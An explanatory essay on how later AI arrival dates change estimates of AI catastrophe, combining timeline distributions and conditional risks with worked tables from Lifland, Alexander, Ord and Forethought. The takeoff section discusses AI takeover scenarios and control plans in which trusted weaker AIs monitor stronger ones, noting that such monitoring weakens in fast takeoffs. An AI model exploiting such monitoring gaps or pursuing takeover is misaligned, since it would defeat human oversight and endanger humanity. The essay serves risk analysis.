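# How slower AI progress changes estimates of AI catastrophe

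## What timelines and risk estimates measure

An estimate of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence combines two judgments: when AI far more capable than people might arrive, if it ever does, and how likely its arrival would be to end in catastrophe. Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People who work on AI safety call the first judgment a "timeline", and they often combine both into a single percentage, "P(doom)". Someone who comes to think that such AI is further off has a reason to revise that percentage, but how far, and sometimes even in which direction, depends on details that an arrival year and a percentage leave out.

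### Which event the date refers to

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. None of these has a precise boundary. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan for entering the cloud, even though they could not say afterwards exactly when they entered it.

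Forecasters set explicit thresholds for the AI capabilities they predict, but these thresholds differ a good deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses the same term for a lower threshold, systems that do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, prefers narrower milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,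 2026) describes two that recur in the group's forecasts. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once an AI company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

The way a survey defines the milestone and phrases the question can move the forecast date by decades. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, conducted in autumn 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and the survey team could not explain the gap. The all-tasks date also depended on the form of the question. It was 17 years away when respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities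 for fixed years. By comparison, the all-tasks date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

Superintelligence may also arrive years after AGI. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI that outperforms the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow AGI within four years, and a 25% chance that it will take more than ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that a "timeline" may refer to, including the first large effects on the physical world, a visible takeover by AI, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Economists usually mean effects on work and growth. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

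### Timeline distributions

Once the event is defined, a forecaster can create a timeline distribution by assigning probabilities to the dates when it might happen and to the possibility that it never does. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The left tail is the probability assigned to the earliest dates, which for now mostly means the years before 2030.

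Published distributions tend to rise steeply to an early peak and then decline over decades. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of early 2026, the curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI able to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

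A median gives one point on such a curve and very little information about the years before it. The two hypothetical forecasters below have the same median.

| Chance that superintelligence arrives | Before 2030 | 2030–2034 | 2035–2039 | 2040–2099 | Not this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 5% |

Both forecasters reach 50% at the end of 2034, so they have the same median date. But A, whose forecast will serve as the running example, puts six times as much probability before 2030 as B does. If 2030 begins without superintelligence, A has to reassign almost a third of the total probability, while B has to reassign only a twentieth.

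Actual forecasts show why the tail needs to be stated separately from the median. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, which many people would hear as "not soon", but he also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The tail and the median can also move in opposite directions. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' combined forecast for the automation of all occupations reached 50% at an earlier date in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, but reached 10% at a later date.

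Ord wants forecasters to give a range instead of a single date, partly for a practical reason. In his experience, most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope the public will read it as a median.

### What a P(doom) figure is a probability of

People use "P(doom)" for two different quantities. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that superintelligence arrives in a stated period. Overall risk is the probability of catastrophe by a stated year, taking into account every possible arrival date and the possibility that superintelligence never arrives. Evidence that superintelligence is far off can lower the overall risk for 2050 without changing the conditional risk.

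Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a risk estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. Those two plainly disagree, but people whose estimates are closer may not disagree at all. Readers can't tell until each person states the outcome, the end year, and whether the estimate is conditional on the AI being built.

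Given the effort AI companies now put into safety, Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will aim to wipe out humanity. He defines that point as the stage at which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping them. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he estimates a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. The chance of either outcome is therefore 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. Both the 20% and the 44% assume that AI reaches the point of no return. Someone who shares these views, but thinks there is a 70% chance of reaching that point by 2060 and that the danger is the same whenever it comes, would put the risk by 2060 at 14% for the first outcome alone and 31% for either. That person could honestly report a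 P(doom) of 14%, 20%, 31% or 44%, depending on which outcomes they count and whether they assume that AI reaches the point of no return.

Surveys add the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues put three versions of an extinction question to different random groups of researchers:

- Asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
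- When the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- With a limit of 100 years added to the first version, the median was again 5% and the mean 14.4%.

The estimate for loss of control was higher than the estimate for the general question. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Perhaps a concrete mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. A fourth question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should raise the risk estimate if it changes anything, yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%. The choice between median and mean also matters, because a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean far above the typical answer, and either figure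 can appear in a headline.

Who answers may matter more than any of this. AI researchers gave that median of 5% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median near 50% for the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk, who answered an adapted version of the same question. But the audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. The organisers had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. The two medians can't show how much of the tenfold gap comes from these differences and how much from a real difference of opinion.

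Selection affects dates in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters, most with some background in AI, who predicted when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, using the same definition as the researchers. Half expected it by 2030. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who give early dates often also give high risk estimates, so it is hard to treat either number as independent support for the other.

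### How forecasters arrive at dates

A review by Sarma and colleagues, largely drafted by language models and checked by RAND staff, groups the methods into surveys, prediction platforms, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. The survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, collects three points from each respondent, each consisting of a year and a probability, then fits a smooth curve through them and averages the curves. The results show what people close to the technology believe, but these people are not trained forecasters, and only 15% of those invited took part. Platforms such as Metaculus pool the predictions of many volunteers and update quickly. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, a platform's question must be one that someone can eventually settle, so it uses a concrete test that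 is usually easier to pass than AGI in the full sense, which makes the forecast date earlier. Models based on computing power estimate how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers will be able to afford it, but estimates of the amount needed differ by orders of magnitude.

Trend extrapolation has become the most closely watched method. The evaluation group METR measures AI models' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a length that seems sufficient to automate a job. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to replace human programmers,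 or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

All of these methods rely on judgment, which usually determines the final estimate. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project but favours its later dates over its earlier ones, partly because he defers to outside opinion, a reason he calls "cowardly". Nobody can yet score forecasters on their AGI predictions, so their records on shorter-term questions are the only guide to their skill, and an imperfect one. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

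### How early dates lose probability

Forecasters can assign less probability to early dates because those dates pass, because measured progress is slow, or because the current method of building AI proves limited.

The passage of time can change a forecast without any new theory. A forecaster who gave 5% to arrival during 2026 must reassign that 5% once the year has ended without it, though where it should go is an open question.

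A measured slowdown can change a forecast before its early dates have passed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions in February 2026 and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Data that arrived by July raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the prediction, so an early measurement can overstate a slowdown.

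Discovering a limit in the method itself would change timelines more drastically. Today's leading systems are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then improve by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. If that approach cannot lead to superintelligence, someone has to invent another one, and every date before 2030 loses most of its probability. Whether the current approach is enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, according to Sarma and colleagues. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, 27% agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only a tenth of those he contacted replied, and they did so before the advances of 2026.

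Those advances have reversed the direction of forecasts. Prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but in 2026 they moved them earlier. The change was modest in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and large in November, when Lifland and colleagues all judged a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%.

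## How arrival dates and conditional risks combine into one figure

The overall risk of catastrophe is a sum. A forecaster divides the future into periods, multiplies the probability that superintelligence first arrives in each period by the conditional risk for that period, and adds the results. Superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, so no catastrophe enters the total twice. The possibility that it never arrives adds nothing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the arrival probabilities, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the conditional risks, then the overall risk R is:

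R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Suppose Forecaster A thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one, and sets the conditional risk at 50% for an arrival before 2030, 35% for one in the 2030s and 20% for one later in the century.

| Arrival | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 2030–2039 | 35% | 35% | 12.25% | 27.25% |
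| 2040–2099 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 32.25% |
| Not this century | 10% | none | 0% | 32.25% |

A's overall risk by 2100 is 32.25%. The decimals only make the arithmetic easier to follow, since nobody knows such a risk to a hundredth of a point. The years before 2030 account for 30% of the arrival probability but 15 of the 32.25 points, almost half of the risk.

A single storyline can't replace this sum. The most likely outcome in each of A's periods is that no catastrophe begins, yet the total probability of one is nearly a third. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, described the same problem with writing scenarios in an interview with Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. If an extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month and the writer always picks the more likely outcome, the event never happens in the story, even though the chance that it happens at least once in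 three years is about two in three.

### The end year

The overall risk in the table's last column is 15% by 2030, 27.25% by 2040 and 32.25% by 2100. Real forecasts can vary far more with the end year. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong records on short-range questions gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2.13% chance by 2100, which is more than 200 times as high.

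Those forecasters also more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, would exist by 2070. Their overall risk must be at least as large as the probability of arrival by 2070 multiplied by the risk given that arrival. So if their answers were consistent, they must have given arrival by 2070 less than a 25% chance. Much of their low estimate therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive by then, and new evidence about dates could have changed it a great deal.

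A figure for risk by 2100 also leaves out any later catastrophe, such as one in 2120, and some forecasters think superintelligence itself may not arrive by 2100. According to a reader's comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which gives the AI Futures Project's ranges for superintelligence, the middle 80% of Lifland's distribution ran from 2028 to 2165, and Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195. Each therefore gave at least a 10% chance to arrival after 2100 or never.

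The table also dates each catastrophe by the arrival of the AI that causes it, which is reasonable if the disaster comes soon after. The 2022 essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks to explain why it might. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it, while a step risk is concentrated in a single dangerous transition. The essay treats superintelligence as a step risk because, after it arrives, either a catastrophe should follow or the superintelligence should turn out to have goals compatible with ours and be able to protect people from later dangers.

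The approximation works less well when a forecast gives dates for AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts only a 25% chance on reaching the point of no return within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance on reaching it within ten. If A's dates referred to AGI, much of the 15% risk "by 2030" would be the risk that AI built before 2030 causes a catastrophe in the 2030s or later.

### The same sum without periods

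Broad periods produce odd jumps. On A's numbers, the conditional risk is 50% on the last day of 2029 and 35% on the next. A forecaster can avoid this by making the periods shorter and shorter, until the sum becomes an integral:

R(T) = ∫ f(t) r(t) dt, for t from 0 to T

Here t is the number of years from now, f(t) is the probability density of arrival at t, r(t) is the conditional risk given arrival at t, and T is the end year.

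The essay on state and step risks suggests one possible r(t). It assumes that the risk would have been 50% if superintelligence had appeared in 2022, and that each further year of AI safety research lowers it by about one percentage point, so that it reaches zero after 50 years. Both numbers are guesses, as the essay acknowledges. Because the decline is linear, if every possible arrival falls within those 50 years, the overall risk is 50% minus one point for each year of the average wait. An average wait of 20 years gives 30%, whether the possible dates lie close together or far apart, and postponing every date by five years lowers the risk by five points.

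A forecaster who rules out an arrival before 2030 may have no reason to postpone later dates as well, for example from 2035 to 2040. But they must reassign the probability they had given to the years before 2030, and the effect on risk depends on where they move it.

### Removing the years before 2030

Suppose A becomes certain that superintelligence won't arrive before 2030. The simplest response is to delete that row and scale up the others until they add to 100% again, which means dividing each by 0.7. The 2030s go from 35% to 50%, the rest of the century from 25% to 35.7%, and "not this century" from 10% to 14.3%. If the conditional risks stay as they were, the overall risk falls for every end year:

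| End year | Risk before the change | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 0% |
| 2040 | 27.25% | 17.5% |
| 2100 | 32.25% | 24.6% |

The estimated risk falls to zero for 2030, by a little over a third for 2040 and by a little under a quarter for 2100. Someone who reports only that the risk "fell by a third" leaves out the most important detail, which is the year the estimate is for.

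Now suppose A instead assumes that any arrival once expected before 2030 will be delayed until the 2030s. The whole 30% moves into that decade, raising its probability to 65%. The risk by 2100 becomes 65% × 35% plus the unchanged 5% from later dates, or 27.75%. The risk by 2040 is 22.75%, compared with 17.5% after scaling.

The two results differ because A redistributes the lost 30 points differently. When A scales up the remaining probabilities, only 15 of those points go to the 2030s. Another 10.7 go to later decades, where the conditional risk is 20%, and 4.3 go to "not this century", where there is no risk. A assumes here that ruling out an early arrival gives no clue about which of the remaining possibilities is true, so their odds stay at 35 to 25 to 10. When A moves all 30 points to the 2030s, A assumes that the forecast was right about how AI would develop and wrong only about how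 fast. The chance of no arrival this century then stays at 10%, even though the predicted early arrival did not happen.

Other destinations are possible too, and they produce a wide range of totals:

| Where A's 30% goes | Overall risk by 2100 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| All to 2030–2039 | 27.75% | 4.5 |
| To every later possibility, in proportion | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| All to 2040–2099 | 23.25% | 9 |
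| All to "not this century" | 17.25% | 15 |

Alexander faced a version of this choice. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, a possibility he hadn't considered when he settled on a 20% P(doom). He leaves his figure at 20% because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause would give 12%, but that assumes a pause would remove the danger, which in A's table means moving the probability to the bottom row.

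Delay by itself lowers an estimate of risk by 2100 if it is long enough to push the danger past 2100, but it does not lower a P(doom) with no end year.

Alexander's other reason for not going down to 12% is that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, for example because progress is slow or because a frightening accident has made governments cautious. The same concern applies to the whole method, because A kept the conditional risks fixed while changing the dates, and whatever makes superintelligence late may also change how dangerous it is when it comes.

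These totals also exclude catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. Alexander estimates that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social collapse. He calls these "fake numbers", but together they come close to his estimate for AI. So if A's overall risk falls by a few percentage points, the risk to humanity from all causes may not fall by the same amount.

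### When removing early dates lowers the risk

A short formula gives the new total without rebuilding the table, as long as the forecaster scales up the remaining possibilities in proportion. Let F be the probability that the forecaster removes, r the conditional risk that went with it, R the old overall risk and R′ the new one. The old overall risk is an average of the risk in the part that goes and the risk in the part that stays, weighted by their probabilities:

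R = F × r + (1 − F) × R′

Solving for the new risk gives:

R′ = (R − F × r) / (1 − F)

For A, this is 32.25% minus 15%, divided by 0.7, which is 24.6% as before.

The formula implies that removing a set of dates lowers the overall risk exactly when the conditional risk for those dates, r, is higher than the old overall risk, R. The same is true of any average. If someone taller than average leaves a room, the average height in the room goes down.

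The relevant comparison is between r and the overall risk, which includes the possibility that superintelligence does not arrive and so poses no risk. Suppose A assigned a conditional risk of 35% to every arrival date. The overall risk by 2100 would be 90% × 35%, or 31.5%. Removing the years before 2030 would still lower it to 30.0%, because the chance of no arrival this century would rise from 10% to 14.3%. If A had been certain of arrival by 2100, the removal would not change the overall risk.

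Removing the possibility of arrival before 2030 can lower the overall risk even if arrival then would be somewhat safer than arrival in the 2030s. With A's original figures for later dates, the conditional risk is 35% for the 2030s, but the average across all remaining possibilities is 24.6%. Removing early arrival would therefore raise the overall risk only if the conditional risk before 2030 were below 24.6%.

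If a forecaster thinks that later superintelligence would be more dangerous, ruling out early dates can raise their estimate of the overall risk. Suppose the conditional risks were 20% before 2030, 35% in the 2030s and 50% after that, with A's arrival probabilities unchanged. Once the dates before 2030 were ruled out, the overall risk by 2100 would rise from 30.75% to 35.4%, while the risk by 2040 would fall from 18.25% to 17.5%. Both changes follow from the rule, because the 20% risk for the early dates is below 30.75% but above 18.25%. On this forecast, two people could disagree about whether a delay had made the world safer and both be right, if one meant the next decade or so and the other meant the century.

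If all the lost probability goes to a single period, the overall risk falls by F × (r − s), where s is the conditional risk in that period. Moving A's 30% to the 2030s therefore lowers the overall risk by 30% × (50% − 35%), or 4.5 percentage points.

### A real forecast from 2022

Few forecasters publish a conditional risk for each arrival period, so this calculation can seldom be done with real numbers. Lifland (2022) published such estimates in *Forecasting thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had found no earlier survey on how the risk varied with the arrival date, so he gave his own estimates and invited readers to add theirs. He estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

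| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The contributions add up to 50.45%, which Lifland took as consistent with the overall figure of about 50% he had started from. He called the exercise exploratory and the numbers a very rough translation of his intuitions. He didn't define AGI in the post, and one reader asked which definition he meant. The arrival probabilities add up to 100% and the last period is open-ended, so the forecast gives no separate probability that AGI never arrives, and the total has no end year.

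Removing all arrival dates before 2030 takes away 9% of the arrival probability and 5.45 points of risk. Dividing the remaining 45% by 0.91 gives a new total of about 49.5%. The overall risk drops by only one point, even though the removed dates include all of the most dangerous ones. Removing only the 1% for arrival before 2025, the part of the forecast that has already expired, lowers the total from 50.45% to 50.3%.

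Lifland's total hardly moves because he put little probability on arrival in the early years and thought it would be only slightly more dangerous than later arrival. His conditional risk averages about 61% for arrival before 2030 and 49.5% for arrival from 2030 on.

The thread led to a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on …* (2022), which used the same arrival periods up to 2100. Forecasters there thought the risk fell much more steeply with later arrival than Lifland did. They put the conditional risk at 50% for both periods before 2030, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059, and 15% for the rest of the century. They had little to gain from accuracy, because nobody would be left to score the question if the catastrophe is extinction. If their conditional risks replace Lifland's, his arrival probabilities stay the same, and the 15% applies to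 all later dates, the overall risk is 22.04%. Excluding the years before 2030, it is 19.27%.

The next table separates the two reasons. Each entry is the fall in overall risk, in percentage points, when the years before 2030 are removed. The right-hand column raises the probability of arrival before 2030 from Lifland's 9% to A's 30% and lowers the probabilities for later periods in proportion.

| Conditional risks | 9% before 2030 | 30% before 2030 |
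|---|---|---|
| Lifland's, from 65% down to 45% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Metaculus crowd's, from 50% down to 15% | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The extra probability on early dates and the steeper slope each roughly triple the effect, so together they make it about nine times as large. Neither assumption is far-fetched. Ord's *Broad Timelines* breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 as 28% on the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% on the next term. Ord gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. The forecasts of November 2026 were for still earlier dates, so these years probably now carry more weight than when either of them wrote.

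There is less evidence on how the conditional risk changes with the arrival date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It rates an AI takeover as less likely in the later worlds but gives no probability for any of the three. A forecaster who uses someone else's dates will therefore often have to estimate the conditional risks, which matter as much as the dates.

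The size of the change therefore depends on how much probability the forecast gives to early arrival, how steeply the conditional risk varies with arrival date, the end year, and where the probability removed from early dates goes. The end year matters a good deal even in Lifland's forecast. Removing the years before 2030 cuts his risk from AGI arriving before 2040 from 20.85% to 16.9%, a fall four times as large as the fall in his total. Where the removed probability goes matters more. If all of the 9% he gave to the years before 2030 moved to the 2030s, his total would fall by only half a point, to 49.95%. If it moved to a new row for "never", the total would fall to 45%, a drop about eleven times as large.

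## Why the risk may depend on when superintelligence arrives

The effect of removing early dates depends on whether superintelligence would be more dangerous if it came early rather than late. Most people who have made numerical estimates think it would be, because they expect a later arrival to follow more years of safety research and government preparation, and to involve a slower takeoff. There is a serious objection to each of these expectations, and together the objections could mean that the risk is about the same at every date, or even higher at later ones.

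### Safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. If this research can make progress, extra years should lower the risk, but nobody has measured how fast. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs several influences and settles on a constant fall of one percentage point a year. Progress slows once researchers have solved the easiest problems, but speeds up as more researchers join the field. Their work also becomes more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because they can be more confident that it will resemble the systems they study.

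Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes a curve instead. In his basic model, safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year:

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the risk if superintelligence arrived today, t is the delay in years, and r sets how fast the risk falls. In the table, both versions start at 50%. For the curve, the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

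| Years of delay | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 17.4% |
| 20 | 30% | 6.1% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.7% |

On the straight line, a five-year delay lowers the risk by five percentage points whenever it happens. On the curve, the first five years of delay lower the risk by 20 points, while years 16 through 20 lower it by only four. A forecaster who believes in the curve should therefore care a great deal whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2032, but hardly at all whether it arrives in 2060 or 2065.

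Extra years help less if researchers spend them on the wrong kind of system. In Forethought's view, today's language models come to understand what people value by learning from human text, so later training can fairly easily get them to behave accordingly. An AI that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as StarCraft would not start with that understanding. Superintelligence will probably grow out of today's models if it comes soon, but it may not if it comes late, and some of the alignment work done on language models could then lose its value. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think that early arrival might be safer, though it still expects the risk to be lower if superintelligence arrives later. A model could also understand human values much better than it acts on them.

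### Preparation, and what can go wrong in the meantime

A government that has used capable AI for a decade should handle superintelligence better than one that has barely started. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, AI research becomes fully automated by the end of that year. Governments and most industries outside software have adopted little AI, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and there is no binding international agreement. In the 2035 scenario, AI at least as good as today's has had years to spread. Officials are used to it and may make better decisions with its help. They have also had longer to notice the danger of an AI takeover and spend money on preventing it.

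But the intervening years carry other dangers. People could use AI well short of superintelligence to design a pandemic, and great powers may be more likely to fight when one seems about to pull ahead. Two Forethought researchers estimated the chance of avoiding such disasters over roughly the next century, assuming that neither an AI nor a tiny group of people seizes control. One put it at 97% in the 2027 world and 95% in the 2045 world, and the other put it at 98.5% and 95.5%. By their estimates, waiting 18 more years adds two or three percentage points of risk.

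Such a pandemic would not count towards the conditional risk of superintelligence, but a war could raise it. McAleese points out that a war between great powers, or just worse relations between them, would make it harder to agree on safety measures and could speed up an AI arms race.

A different country or company may also be in the lead if superintelligence arrives later. One of the two Forethought researchers gives the United States a 95% chance of reaching AGI before China in the 2027 world, 80% in the 2035 world and 50% in the 2045 world. Forethought worries about China mostly because of who would hold power afterwards. A change of leader raises the risk of an AI takeover only if the new leader takes fewer precautions, which could happen with a new American company as easily as with a Chinese one. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would have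 to rebuild those relationships if the lead changed.

### The speed of takeoff

Many plans for keeping control of a powerful AI rely on a slightly weaker one that people already trust. The trusted AI monitors the new one, helps train it, looks for security holes it might exploit and does alignment research. If capabilities rise slowly, the gap between the two stays small. In a fast takeoff, the best trusted system may be much weaker than the one it has to watch, and people have less time to notice that something is wrong.

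Later arrival should usually mean a slower takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, because whatever makes human-level AI harder to reach also makes the later improvements harder. Suppose researchers need ten more improvements to reach human-level AI and another ten to reach superintelligence, and each takes three months. Human-level AI arrives in two and a half years. If AI then makes research five times as fast, the remaining ten improvements take six months. If each improvement were twice as hard, human-level AI would take five years and the takeoff would last a year.

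Actual forecasting models link the two in a similar way. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) predicts both when AI will fully automate coding and when superintelligence will follow. It forecasts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Forethought adds that AI may improve itself more slowly if takeoff comes later. AI could write better software, design better chips or run the factories that make more of them. Better software can arrive within days or weeks, while new factories take years, and AI will probably automate the fast processes first. An early takeoff would therefore come mainly from better software, while a late one is more likely to depend on the slower work of making more chips.

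The length of the takeoff is very uncertain. The older analysis *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measured it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming AGI by 2100, its author gave a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, a 50% chance of less than three years, and a 20% chance of ten years or more.

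Progress can also be fast even if superintelligence arrives late. If chip production keeps growing while something else holds AI back, such as a missing idea or a ban on large training runs, developers will have far more computing power than they need once that obstacle is gone. They could run huge numbers of AI copies at once and go through several stages of progress in one jump. People who work on AI call this unused computing power a hardware overhang. It would also let more developers build superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team. Bostrom mentions an extreme version in which superintelligence runs on consumer hardware and no government can control who builds it.

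Slowing chip production would not remove every overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* identifies software efficiency, meaning how much more an AI could get out of existing chips, as the largest overhang and the one that a takeoff would use up fastest. The cause of a delay therefore matters as much as its length. Takeoff should be slower if every step has become harder, but superintelligence could arrive late and suddenly if one missing piece has delayed progress.

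### How long waiting pays

McAleese compared one year's gain from alignment research with one year's exposure to other dangers, using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats together add about 0.003% a year to the risk of existential catastrophe, about 1/300 of the one percentage point that a year of alignment research removes. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence. Risks from new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are larger. They come to about 8% a century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly, which is about a twelfth of the gain from alignment research. But if alignment research has diminishing returns, its yearly gain will eventually fall below the yearly danger from other technologies.

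Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, set up this trade-off formally. Suppose other threats cause a catastrophe at a rate of h a year and the risk from superintelligence follows Bostrom's curve. The chance of getting through both is:

e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first factor shrinks as the wait goes on, and the second grows. Their product is highest when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to h / (h + r). If h is 0.1% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the product peaks when the risk is about 0.9%. Falling to that level from 50% takes about 38 years.

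Bostrom uses the same curve but arrives at a much shorter delay, because he looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the longest lives. About one in 40 of them die each year, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut this to one in 1,400. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best time to launch under his formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still almost 19%. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

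In Binder's and Bostrom's models, risk falls with time in the same way, but the acceptable level of risk differs. A forecaster can use the risk curve without accepting Bostrom's view of when to launch.

### Forethought's three worlds

Forethought ranks its worlds by the risk of an AI takeover but gives no figures for that risk. The figures in its appendix are two researchers' separate estimates of the value of the future if no takeover happens.

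| AI research fully automated by | Risk of AI takeover | Value without takeover, first estimate | Value without takeover, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Highest | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | Lower | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | Lowest | 0.14 | 0.043 |

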